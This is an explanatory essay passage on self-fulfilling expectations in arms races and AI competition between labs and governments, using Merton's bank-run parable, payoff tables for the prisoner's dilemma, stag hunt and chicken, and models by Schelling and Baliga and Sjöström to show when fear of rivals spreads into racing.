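# Whether Expecting Rivals to Defect Makes Them Defect: Arms Races and AI Competition

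## What it means for an expected defection to be self-fulfilling

Governments and companies that compete over a dangerous technology often justify their speed by saying that if they don't build it, their rivals will, and that stopping would only give those rivals the lead. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that supporters of the American atomic bomb project reasoned this way during the Second World War, as did supporters of the American missile build-up of the late 1950s. The same reasoning is now a standard reply to proposals to slow down artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026, President Donald Trump told CBS News, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," as Financial Express reports in *'China has no guardrails'*. A few months earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a fear among American AI companies and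 policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. An essay in Time set out the same argument as it applies to individual labs, that if a careful lab pauses, the future may fall to a reckless one.

An expected defection is self-fulfilling when acting on the expectation helps cause the defection. Suppose one government speeds up its AI programme because it expects a rival to do so, and the rival sees this and speeds up too. If the rival would have sped up anyway, the first government's expectation was correct, and it might have lost the lead by holding back. Otherwise, it helped to create the danger it feared. In some races the expectation makes no difference, because the parties would have raced anyway for money or prestige.

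### Races and best responses

A race is a competition in which each party gains by being ahead, but all may lose from the speed itself. A party holds back, or cooperates, when it limits arming or development on the understanding that others do the same. It defects when it arms, accelerates or cuts safety although mutual restraint was possible.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, worldspiritsockpuppet argues that the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't show that going fast is the best selfish move for each of them. People who overlook this tend to assume that their competitors are immovably committed to winning, and then give up on coordinating with them.

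In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a party's best response is the action with the highest payoff for it, given what it expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can get a higher payoff by changing only its own. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers show only how each party ranks the outcomes.

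| | B holds back | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by defecting, so it holds back. If A expects B to defect, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by defecting, so it defects. The same is true for B. The game therefore has two equilibria, in which both hold back or both defect, and both parties prefer the first. Their expectations, not the payoffs, determine which one they end up in. A game with these preferences is a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) ascribes such preferences to states that might race to build artificial superintelligence.

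If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 2 to 4, A does better by defecting whether B holds back (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a game with payoffs in this order, and then dispute it. With these payoffs, A would defect even if it trusted B completely, so the opening argument's "because they will" no longer explains A's decision.

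### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He used it for a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour which "makes the originally false conception come true".

Robert Merton illustrates the self-fulfilling prophecy with an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Factory workers queue to withdraw their savings, other depositors see the queue and join it, and within two days the bank is ruined. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals cause the insolvency that the depositors feared.

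Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that a depositor loses little by withdrawing money from a sound bank but may lose everything by leaving it in a failing one, and that waiting for better information adds to the danger. Withdrawing can therefore be sensible even for someone who thinks the rumour is probably false. Biggs applies the same logic to what he calls reactive conflict, in which one side attacks because it believes the other is aggressive, and the other fights back because it was attacked.

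One of Merton's examples of a self-fulfilling prophecy is an arms race between two nations that come to believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the anticipation of war helps cause it. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

The word "false" in Merton's definition is hard to apply when people have no settled disposition beforehand. Suppose police believe an unruly crowd is violent and charge it, and the crowd fights back. The crowd may not have been disposed either to fight or to stay peaceful before the charge. Biggs asks whether the crowd would have gone home if the police had shown restraint. If so, the belief made the difference, and he is content to call it "false or arbitrary". The same test works for races. A government may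 not decide whether to race until it sees what its rival does. The rival's expectation that it will defect then counts as false at first if the government would have held back when left alone.

### Four kinds of belief about a rival

Suppose a party defects because it expects its rival to defect. Whether that expectation is self-fulfilling depends on how the rival responds to defection and how it would have responded to restraint.

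| If the party had held back, the rival would have... | Now that the party defects, the rival... | The expectation was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| defected | defects | a correct forecast |
| held back | defects | a self-fulfilling belief |
| defected | holds back | a self-defeating belief |
| held back | holds back | a plain mistake |

A merely correct forecast reflects the facts without causing them, so the rival would have acted the same way had the forecast been different. Such forecasts are common, since banks do fail because they are insolvent and enemies do attack because they are aggressive. Biggs suggests that self-fulfilling prophecies depend on correct forecasts being common, much as forged banknotes pass most easily when most notes are genuine.

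Merton mentioned self-defeating beliefs, which he called "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. In a race, a state's fear of defection is self-defeating when it leads the state to arm and so deters a rival that had meant to exploit its restraint. The rival backs down, as in the game of chicken. Arming is only one way to prevent the feared defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend that governments expecting an opponent to race use deterrence and several kinds of cooperation, because these could make the opponent less likely to race. If an official's warning of a race leads to a treaty that prevents it, the warning will later look mistaken.

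A self-confirming belief is one that a party's experience never contradicts, even if it is false. The table does not show such beliefs because they depend on what the party observes. A party that always defects only sees how its rival responds to defection. In the first two rows, the rival responds by defecting, so the party can go on believing for decades that "they would have done it whatever we did". Game theorists formalize this idea as the self-confirming equilibrium. A self-fulfilling belief, by contrast, becomes true. Both can occur in one episode if "they will defect" comes true while "they would have defected anyway" stays false and nobody finds out. Merton wrote that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

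Biggs's definition requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the causal order. He therefore excludes conventions such as driving on the left, because British drivers know that they keep left because everyone else does. This requirement is probably too strict for arms races, since two governments may both understand that each arms only because the other does and still find no way to stop.

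### The four-part test

An episode of racing counts as self-fulfilling only if four facts hold:

1. A party expected its rivals to defect.
2. That expectation, and not profit, ambition or domestic politics, moved it to defect.
3. The rivals would otherwise have held back.
4. The rivals defected in response.

The expectation is usually easy to document, since leaders announce it, but that doesn't show that it caused their actions. Biggs raises this problem with Merton's own main application of the concept, in which white Americans believed Black Americans were intellectually inferior and therefore denied them a decent education. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, and he asks whether white Americans would have paid for equal schools if that belief alone had changed.

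The equivalent question for an AI company is whether it would have slowed down if it had been confident that its competitors would too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives reasons to doubt this in some cases. It accepts that some people who warn of a race with China are sincere, but reports that others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, said that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the AI story. Companies with that much at stake have reasons to hurry whatever China intends. Even where motives were mixed, though, fear of a rival may have tipped a decision that profit alone would not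 have settled.

The hardest claim to establish is that the rivals would otherwise have held back, because no one can observe what didn't happen. The surest test would be to change one side's belief and watch how the other side responds. Researchers can run similar experiments on patients by using placebos, but they can't run them on governments.

Even bank runs are doubtful examples of self-fulfilling expectations. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's parable. The banks that failed in the 1930s already differed from the survivors in their underlying finances, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a while, as seems to have happened in 1893, but many of these banks reopened. So in many panics, depositors may have predicted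 bank failures rather than caused them. Economists needed a large set of comparable financial records to find this out, and nobody has a similar set for arms races.

The next best evidence is a decision the rival made for its own reasons. *Are you really in a race?* cites Nazi Germany's decision against a full-scale bomb project in 1942 and the Soviet Union's decision against a build-up of intercontinental missiles in 1958. The United States sprinted to build these weapons both times. Such decisions are good evidence of what a rival intended at the time but weaker evidence of what it would have done later, and they are of little use to an opponent who learns of them too late.

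The question is still open for AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in July 2025, argue that no actor is certain to race, and that a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed that China was pursuing an AGI race, and they conclude that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They take no position on what to do against an opponent who will race no matter what, so they don't address the readers they most need to persuade, those who think China is such an opponent.

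ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American labs so closely, learning from their models and from methods they have already proven. These estimates imply that an American slowdown would slow China as well. But Chinese labs could slow down because they had less to copy, and may still be going as fast as they can, so their slowing would not show that China would choose to hold back if the United States did.

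A case can also satisfy the first three parts of the test and fail on the rivals' response. Imagine two makers of surgical robots, Northfield and Selby, each of which plans a year-long safety trial before selling its next model. Northfield's directors hear that Selby will skip its trial. They can afford their own trial and their investors are in no hurry, but they cancel it, and the minutes give Selby's expected defection as the only reason. The rumour is wrong, because Selby's board has already voted to go ahead. Northfield launches early. Selby sees this and still runs its trial, because the hospitals it supplies refuse to buy an untested machine. Northfield expected defection, defected for that reason alone, and faced a rival that would have held back, but its belief never came true.

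If the hospitals instead buy whichever robot reaches them first, Selby cancels its trial in the week of Northfield's launch, and all four facts hold. Northfield's directors will probably conclude from the news that they were right about Selby.

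## The payoffs and numbers of players that make expectations decisive

Selby kept its safety trial in one version of that story and cancelled it in the other, and the only difference was what its customers would buy. A party's payoffs determine whether an expected defection gives it a reason to defect. When two parties each choose between holding back and defecting, each has four payoffs to compare:

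- T (temptation), for defecting while the other holds back
- R (reward), for mutual restraint
- P (punishment), for mutual defection
- S (the "sucker's payoff"), for holding back while the other defects

Different rankings of these payoffs produce different games, and suspicion does not have the same effect in all of them.

### Four games

| Game | Ranking | Best response to expected restraint | Best response to expected defection |
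| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | defect | defect |
| Trust dilemma | R > T > P > S | hold back | defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | defect | hold back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | defect | defect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep quiet than if both inform. A suspect's expectations about his partner therefore don't change his choice. If he expects his partner to keep quiet, he informs in order to go free, and if he expects his partner to inform, he does the same to avoid the longest sentence.

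Game theorists also call the trust dilemma a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) describes hunters surrounding a stag. If all of them stay, all eat well. If one leaves to chase a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, the one who left eats a little and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so a hunter who is sure of the others stays. He leaves only if he fears that someone else will leave first. If the others see him go and chase rabbits too, his fear comes true.

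In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Swerving alone is humiliating, but a collision is worse. A driver who expects the other to keep going does best to swerve, so pessimism produces restraint. This pessimism can still be self-fulfilling, because once one driver swerves, the other does best to keep going, but the result is a one-sided defeat rather than a race. The drivers collide when each is confident that the other will swerve, so in a crisis with these payoffs the dangerous belief is that the rival will back down. Each side also gains by looking unstoppable, which is why arming first can work as a deterrent.

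In a deadlock, at least one party prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. Each correctly expects the other to race, but the expectation has no effect on what either does. A deadlock looks like a prisoner's dilemma from the outside because everyone defects in both, but both parties would welcome an enforceable treaty only in a prisoner's dilemma. Oye therefore advises analysts who see a conflict to check for deadlock before they ask why the parties failed to cooperate. He credits similar advice to Wagner (1983), whose *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict.

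Two rivals may also rank the outcomes differently. If A has the preferences of a trust dilemma and B those of a prisoner's dilemma, B defects regardless and A defects in response. A is right to expect B to defect, even though A would have held back if B had too. If B instead has the preferences of chicken, *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) shows that the game has no equilibrium in which each party settles on one action. A wants to match what B does, and B wants to do the opposite of A. When A holds back, B defects. A then defects too, so B holds back, A does the same, and B defects again.

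### Fear and greed

Parties in these games have two possible motives to defect. Fear is P − S, the amount a party loses by holding back when the other defects. Greed is T − R, the amount it gains by exploiting the other's restraint. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, use these words only for differences in payoffs, not for emotions. Each is a reason to defect if it is positive. In the prisoner's dilemma both are positive, in the trust dilemma only fear is, and in chicken only greed is. If both are negative, nobody has a reason to defect. Both are also positive in the deadlock in the table, so telling it apart from a prisoner's dilemma requires comparing R with P.

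A party that expects its rival to defect defects out of fear, because it can exploit only a rival that holds back. Reassurance can therefore prevent a race in a trust dilemma, where each party prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a reassured party still defects, but to exploit its rival rather than to protect itself.

### How much trust restraint requires

A party is rarely certain what its rival will do. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. If A holds back, its average payoff is pR + (1 − p)S. If A defects, its average payoff is pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back pays more when

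p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is A's advantage from holding back if B does too, multiplied by the probability that B does. The right side is A's loss from holding back alone, multiplied by the probability that B defects. The two sides are equal at the critical belief:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In a trust dilemma, A does better by holding back if p is above this value and by defecting if p is below it. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the critical belief is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. If A thinks B is 75% likely to hold back, restraint gives A an average of 3 and defection gives 2.75. At 60%, restraint gives 2.4 and defection gives 2.6.

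So A defects even when it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will cooperate, much as a depositor may sensibly withdraw money from a bank that he thinks is probably sound. The expectation behind a self-fulfilling race can therefore be quite weak. With these payoffs, A defects whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will defect is more than one in three.

In a trust dilemma between parties that are unsure of each other, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their ranking. Raising R from 4 to 100 leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the critical belief to 2%, so A would hold back even if it thought B almost certain to defect. Lowering S from 0 to −97, as might happen if a state that held back alone risked conquest, raises the critical belief to 99%. Oye writes that in games played only once, the ranking matters but, in theory, the sizes do not. That is true of the prisoner's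 dilemma, because defecting is better there whatever the other party does.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argues that cooperation is more likely when exploitation does the victim little harm and gains the exploiter little, when mutual cooperation is very valuable and its absence very harmful, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. He argues this using the prisoner's dilemma, but in a single round of that game none of these conditions would change a rational party's choice as long as the payoffs kept the same ranking. In a trust dilemma, each condition has a direct effect, because the payoffs set the critical belief and the expectation of cooperation is p. If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, raising R or S by one point, or lowering T or P by one point, reduces the critical belief from two thirds to one half.

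Some steps that reduce a party's temptation to defect also leave it more exposed. A government that stations troops on an ally's threatened frontier has less to gain by abandoning the ally, but Oye points out that it has more reason to fear that the ally will exploit it. If the deployment lowered T from 3 to 2 but also lowered S from 0 to −2, the government's critical belief would still be two thirds.

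### Why the better outcome can be the riskier choice

In the worked example, both parties prefer mutual restraint (4 points each) to mutual defection (2 each). But if A has no idea what B will do and treats both actions as equally likely, it averages 2 points by holding back and 2.5 by defecting. A loses two points by wrongly trusting B (0 instead of 2) but only one by wrongly distrusting it (3 instead of 4).

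John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the term "risk-dominant" for the equilibrium that is safer in this sense. When both parties have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff against a rival equally likely to cooperate or defect. Mutual defection is risk-dominant when P − S is larger than R − T, that is, when the critical belief is above one half.

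*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes mutual defection as the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt in general, and warns that a population may end up there. The warning is sound, but mutual defection isn't risk-dominant in every stag hunt. If R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the critical belief is one third, and mutual restraint is both the better outcome and the risk-dominant one. Knowing that a race is a trust dilemma is therefore not enough to determine how fragile restraint is.

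Risk dominance also affects where a large population ends up over time. Suppose its members meet in pairs, usually choose the best response to what others have been doing, and occasionally choose at random. If the critical belief is two thirds, a restrained population tips into defection once slightly more than a third of its members happen to defect. A defecting population recovers only if more than two thirds happen to hold back, which is much less likely. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* cites several models with this kind of persistent randomness that favour the risk-dominant outcome. It also points out that the range of starting points leading to a given outcome can be tiny under one learning rule and very large under another.

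### More than two parties

Now suppose that several parties have payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and that a single defection removes the benefit of restraint for everyone, as in the stag hunt. A party that holds back gets 4 if all the others do too and 0 otherwise, while a party that defects gets 3 if all the others hold back and 2 otherwise. The critical belief is still two thirds, but it is now the probability that every other party holds back.

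Suppose A thinks each of the others will hold back with probability q, and that their choices are independent. With n parties in total, the probability that all the others hold back is qⁿ⁻¹. With five parties, q⁴ must be at least two thirds, so A must be about 90% sure of each rival. With ten parties, q⁹ must be at least two thirds, so A must be about 96% sure of each. If A is only 90% sure of each of nine rivals, the chance that all nine hold back is 39%.

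This arithmetic keeps q fixed as the group grows, but Oye gives reasons to expect trust to fall. When more governments are involved, each finds it harder to work out what the others want and to agree on terms with them. He contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to resolve, with the crisis of 1914, which involved many more. A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, can't control its own bureaucracy or can't reliably tell cooperation from defection.

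Defection is also harder to punish with more players. Oye imagines twenty prisoners instead of two, any one of whom could get all the others convicted by confessing. Answering one confession with another would hurt everyone, including those who had stayed silent, and could spread defection through the whole group.

### Changing the assumptions

Requiring every party to hold back is a strict condition, and many dangers can be avoided without it. The table shows how much A must trust each rival if restraint can still succeed when one or two rivals defect, assuming the same payoffs and independent choices.

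| Total parties | All rivals must hold back | One rival may defect | Two rivals may defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.42 | – |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

If restraint can survive even one defector, suspicion does much less damage. But these figures assume that A still gets more by joining successful restraint (4) than by defecting from it (3). That would be true if, for example, only participants shared the benefits of an agreement.

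The results change if defectors also enjoy the benefits. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) analyses games in which everyone benefits once enough parties cooperate, but only those who cooperate make a sacrifice. When all must cooperate, these games behave like a two-party stag hunt. When fewer are enough, a party gains by cooperating only if that brings the total up to the required number. Otherwise, either too few others are cooperating for it to help, or enough already are without it.

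Suppose five parties get a benefit only if at least four of them hold back. Party A's restraint then makes the difference only if exactly three of the other four hold back. If each of them does so independently with probability q, the chance of this is 4q³(1 − q), which is never more than about 0.42. So if what A gives up by holding back is worth more than about 42% of the benefit, no degree of trust makes restraint worthwhile. If all five had to hold back, enough trust would make restraint worthwhile whenever the benefit exceeded what A gave up. Allowing for one defector therefore changes the problem from fear that others will defect to greed, the temptation to benefit from others' restraint without holding back.

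Rivals' choices may also be correlated, for example because they face the same regulator, depend on the same supplier or react to the same accident. If all of A's rivals would make the same choice, the probability that all hold back equals the probability that a given rival does. A then needs only a 0.67 probability that each rival will hold back, whether it has four rivals or nine. Correlation therefore makes suspicion less damaging when every party must hold back. It can make suspicion more damaging when restraint can survive some defections. Suppose A thinks each of four rivals has a 0.8 probability of holding back, and needs only two of them to do so. The chance of success is 97% if they choose independently but only 80% if they all choose together, because a single event could make all four defect.

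*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) applies correlation to A's own choice as well. If two players know that they reason alike, each can expect the other to make the same decision. In the worked example, A then compares only 4 for mutual restraint with 2 for mutual defection, so it holds back. The paper finds that under this reasoning mutual cooperation is the only solution of the stag hunt, whatever the exact payoffs. The argument depends on A treating its own decision as evidence about B's, which standard game theory doesn't allow when the players choose independently. A's decision would also be weak evidence about the choice of a rival with different payoffs or information.

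A doesn't have to trust parties that are too far behind for their defection to matter. If ten parties are in a race but only A and two others are close enough to the lead to matter, A needs to expect each of those two to cooperate with a probability of at least 0.82, rather than each of nine with a probability of at least 0.96. But how far behind a party is may be a poor measure of how much harm it can do. Oye gives the example of an embargo on strategic technology, which a single supplier can defeat by selling to the target. A laggard may also catch up while the leaders hold back, and then they have to trust it as well.

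The prospect of new rivals makes suspicion more damaging. Suppose A thinks each of four rivals is 95% likely to hold back, which gives an 81% chance that all of them do. An independent 20% chance that a newcomer will enter the race and spoil the restraint lowers the chance of success to 65%, and A then does better by defecting. If the chance of such a newcomer is above one in three, A does better by defecting even if it trusts the existing rivals completely. Oye cites an argument by Shibley Telhami that defection can pay by discouraging others from entering, but adds that cooperation can also attract newcomers whose entry benefits everyone. The existing rivals may see only that A has defected, so fear of outsiders can end restraint among parties that trusted one another.

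### Games played once and races that last for years

These games have a single round, but real races last for years, and the parties watch and respond to each other. Oye argues that repetition makes cooperation more likely in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because a party that defects now can expect less cooperation later. In chicken, repetition may make cooperation less likely, since a driver who refuses to swerve in one round may frighten the other into swerving in the next.

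The objection is right that the prisoner's dilemma is often the wrong model of a long race. Suppose two parties play one every year with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and that after each year there is an 80% chance that the contest continues. Each party chooses between two policies. It can always defect, or it can hold back until the other defects and then defect for good. On average the contest lasts five years, with these total payoffs:

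| A's policy | B holds back conditionally | B always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back conditionally** | 15 | 4 |
| **A always defects** | 9 | 5 |

These totals are ranked as in a trust dilemma, with a critical belief of one seventh. Repetition has lowered the trust that restraint requires, but it has also made expectations matter where they previously did not. If the chance of another year falls below one half, the ranking is again that of a prisoner's dilemma.

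*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reports a related pattern in a simulation of two rules for learning how to play. Selfish learning wins when the players have little time to learn. With a longer horizon, whichever rule is more common at the start can win. Once the horizon reaches about 60 learning steps, a small minority using the less selfish rule is enough to drive out selfish learning. A long enough horizon can therefore make the starting point irrelevant again, but with an outcome that favours cooperation.

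Long races can also spread without anyone forming expectations about rivals. Kitts and colleagues simulated organisations that played prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours and copied whichever neighbour had done best. Unlike in a single round, the sizes of fear and greed strongly affected how much cooperation survived. A temporary reduction in fear or increase in greed could have lasting effects. The researchers found the same broad pattern in a network of 2,400 large American companies linked by shared directors. A company that cuts safety because it is copying a successful competitor fails the second part of the four-part test, because it did not act on an expectation of defection.

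The single-round analysis still applies to some decisions within a long contest. Oye notes that repetition helps cooperation only if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, care enough about later rounds and face much the same payoffs each time. Military budgets often meet these conditions, because a government can answer this year's increase with one of its own next year. A surprise attack doesn't meet them if striking first gives a large advantage, because the attack changes what the victim can do afterwards. The same would be true of a technological lead large enough to stop the loser from responding. A party deciding whether to try for such a lead, or judging whether its rival is about to, has to use the single-round critical belief, however many years of restraint came before.

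## How a small doubt about rivals can spread into a race

To decide whether its trust in a rival reaches the critical belief, a party has to consider what the rival expects it to do. Doubt on one side can therefore create doubt on the other.

### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American defence think tank RAND that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to shoot first. Schelling asked whether a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself could grow as each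 side considered what the other feared.

He found that small doubts don't build on each other when both players calculate calmly. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. Both sides know the probability that the other will attack for no good reason, through irrationality or by accident. Each should hold back as long as the other's probability is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack, so the limit here is 50%. If the probability is 20% on both sides, each averages 0.64 by choosing peace and 0.4 by attacking. Each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so further rounds of "he thinks I think" don't give either side a reason to attack. If A's probability is above the limit, B attacks in self-defence, and A foresees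 this and attacks too.

The formula also shows why an advantage to moving first makes peace fragile. If h rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each side can tolerate only a 10% chance of an unprovoked attack. If h is above 1, attacking is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to stay peaceful, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling therefore judged nuclear forces by whether they could survive a first strike rather than by their size. Two gunfighters who were each sure of living long enough to shoot back would have little reason to draw first. A side can even benefit from visibly reducing its ability to launch a surprise attack, because its rival then has less reason to strike in self-defence. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that expecting aggression encourages aggression when the first-mover advantage is large and conflict does little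 damage. Otherwise it encourages restraint, as in the game of chicken.

Fears compound when they directly make an attack more likely, rather than only influencing a calculated choice. A householder facing a burglar may shoot out of nervousness, which makes the burglar more nervous, which frightens the householder further. Governments can get into the same position through their warning systems. A system may miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and reducing the chance of one error raises the chance of the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack usually sets its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

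### Reasoning back from a known end

Restraint can also fail because both sides know when their contest will end, in which case each is right to expect the other to defect. Suppose the yearly prisoner's dilemma described earlier will certainly stop after year ten. In year ten there is no future cooperation to lose, so both parties defect. In year nine, both know that holding back won't bring restraint in year ten, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier year, so restraint never begins. This reasoning can't start if there is always an 80% chance of another year, because no year is certain to be the last.

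A trust dilemma doesn't have to unravel this way, because in the last round each party still prefers to hold back if the other does. But small risks can add up over many rounds. Schelling imagines two sides that take turns deciding whether to attack, and reasons back from the last turn. Suppose h is 0.5 and each side has a 5% chance of attacking irrationally at each of its turns. With five turns each, the chance that a given side attacks irrationally at some point is 23%, and both sides still choose to hold back. With twenty turns each, the chance is 64%, so whichever side moves first attacks at once.

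### How a few committed racers can make everyone arm

Schelling's players know exactly how likely an unprovoked attack is, but governments are usually less sure how much a rival wants to arm. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that under this kind of uncertainty, the fears of rational parties can compound after all.

In their model, two parties decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a party c, which may include political and psychological costs as well as money. A party that builds alone gains µ from having the better weapons, and a party that fails to build when its rival does loses d. The payoffs to one party are:

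| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Party arms** | −c | µ − c |
| **Party does not arm** | −d | 0 |

Each party knows its own cost but only the range and likelihood of its rival's. If it thinks the rival will arm with probability q, it averages µ(1 − q) − c by arming and −dq by not arming. It therefore arms if

c ≤ µ(1 − q) + dq.

Suppose that µ = 0.05 and d = 1, so a party arms if its cost is at most 0.05 + 0.95q. A party with a cost below 0.05 is a committed racer, because it arms even if q is zero. A party with a cost between 0.05 and 1 has the preferences of a trust dilemma.

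Now suppose that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.9. About 5.6% of parties are then committed racers. Everyone else knows that a rival has at least a 5.6% chance of arming, so parties with costs of up to 0.103 arm in self-defence. That raises the share that arms to 11.4%, so parties with costs of up to 0.158 arm too, and so on. After twelve such steps, everyone arms. If costs instead range from 0 to 1.2, the process stops when 20% of parties arm.

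| Steps of reasoning | Share that arms, costs from 0 to 0.9 | Share that arms, costs from 0 to 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (committed racers only) | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 62.7% | 17.6% |
| 12 | 100% | 19.0% |
| Final share | 100% | 20% |

Arming spreads like an epidemic. In the narrower range, each extra percentage point of parties that arm leads another 1.06 points to arm out of fear, so the spread never dies out. In the wider range, it leads only another 0.79 points to arm, so each wave is smaller than the last. One party in six in the wider range also has a cost above 1 and would not arm even if its rival were certain to. Only about a fifth of the 20% that still arm are committed racers, and the rest arm because they expect that others might.

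Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for the doubt to reach everyone. Let F(c) be the share of parties with costs of c or less, and let c̄ be the highest possible cost. They assume that c̄ is below d, so every party would arm against a rival that was certain to arm. Their "multiplier condition" is that

F(c)d ≥ c for every c from 0 to c̄.

With d = 1, this means that at least 10% of parties must have costs of 0.1 or less, at least 20% must have costs of 0.2 or less, and so on. If the condition holds, the game has only one equilibrium for any µ above zero, and in it everyone arms. If the condition fails and µ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some parties hold back. Costs spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 satisfy the condition. The range from 0 to 1.2 breaks the assumption about c̄, but *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) also analyses that case and finds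 a single equilibrium, which here is the 20% in the table.

The committed racers can be extremely rare. If µ were 0.001, only one party in 900 would be a committed racer in the narrower range, yet everyone would still arm after 44 further steps of reasoning. No government is likely to reason that far, so the theorem is probably a better guide to the direction of fear's effect than to its size.

The theorem also requires wide uncertainty about costs. Suppose that 1% of parties were committed racers and all the others had costs between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the most easily frightened of the others would arm only if it saw at least a 37% chance of its rival arming, so the doubt would not spread. The doubt also doesn't have to spread if one party's cost is public. If everyone knew that B's cost was above 0.103, B could hold back despite the 5.6% chance that A was a committed racer, and A could hold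 back too if it wasn't one.

In the example where everyone arms, 89% of pairs contain no committed racer. Both parties in such a pair would have held back if each had been confident that the other would too. Jervis argued that such spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them, but in this example everyone arms even though nobody misjudges the odds. These pairs almost pass the four-part test. They fall short only because the parties choose at the same time, so each responds to the arming it expects rather than to arming it has seen.

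### Doubts about the situation both sides face

In that model, a party can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own. The theory of global games deals with a different doubt, in which parties have slightly different information about facts that affect them both. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the approach in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) applies it to states unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence.

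The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if technology favours attack and a trust dilemma if it favours defence. In the trust dilemma, the payoffs could be the 4, 3, 2 and 0 used earlier, with a critical belief of two thirds. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the balance between attack and defence, where a low reading indicates that attack has the advantage. A state with a very low reading knows that it is in a prisoner's dilemma and defects.

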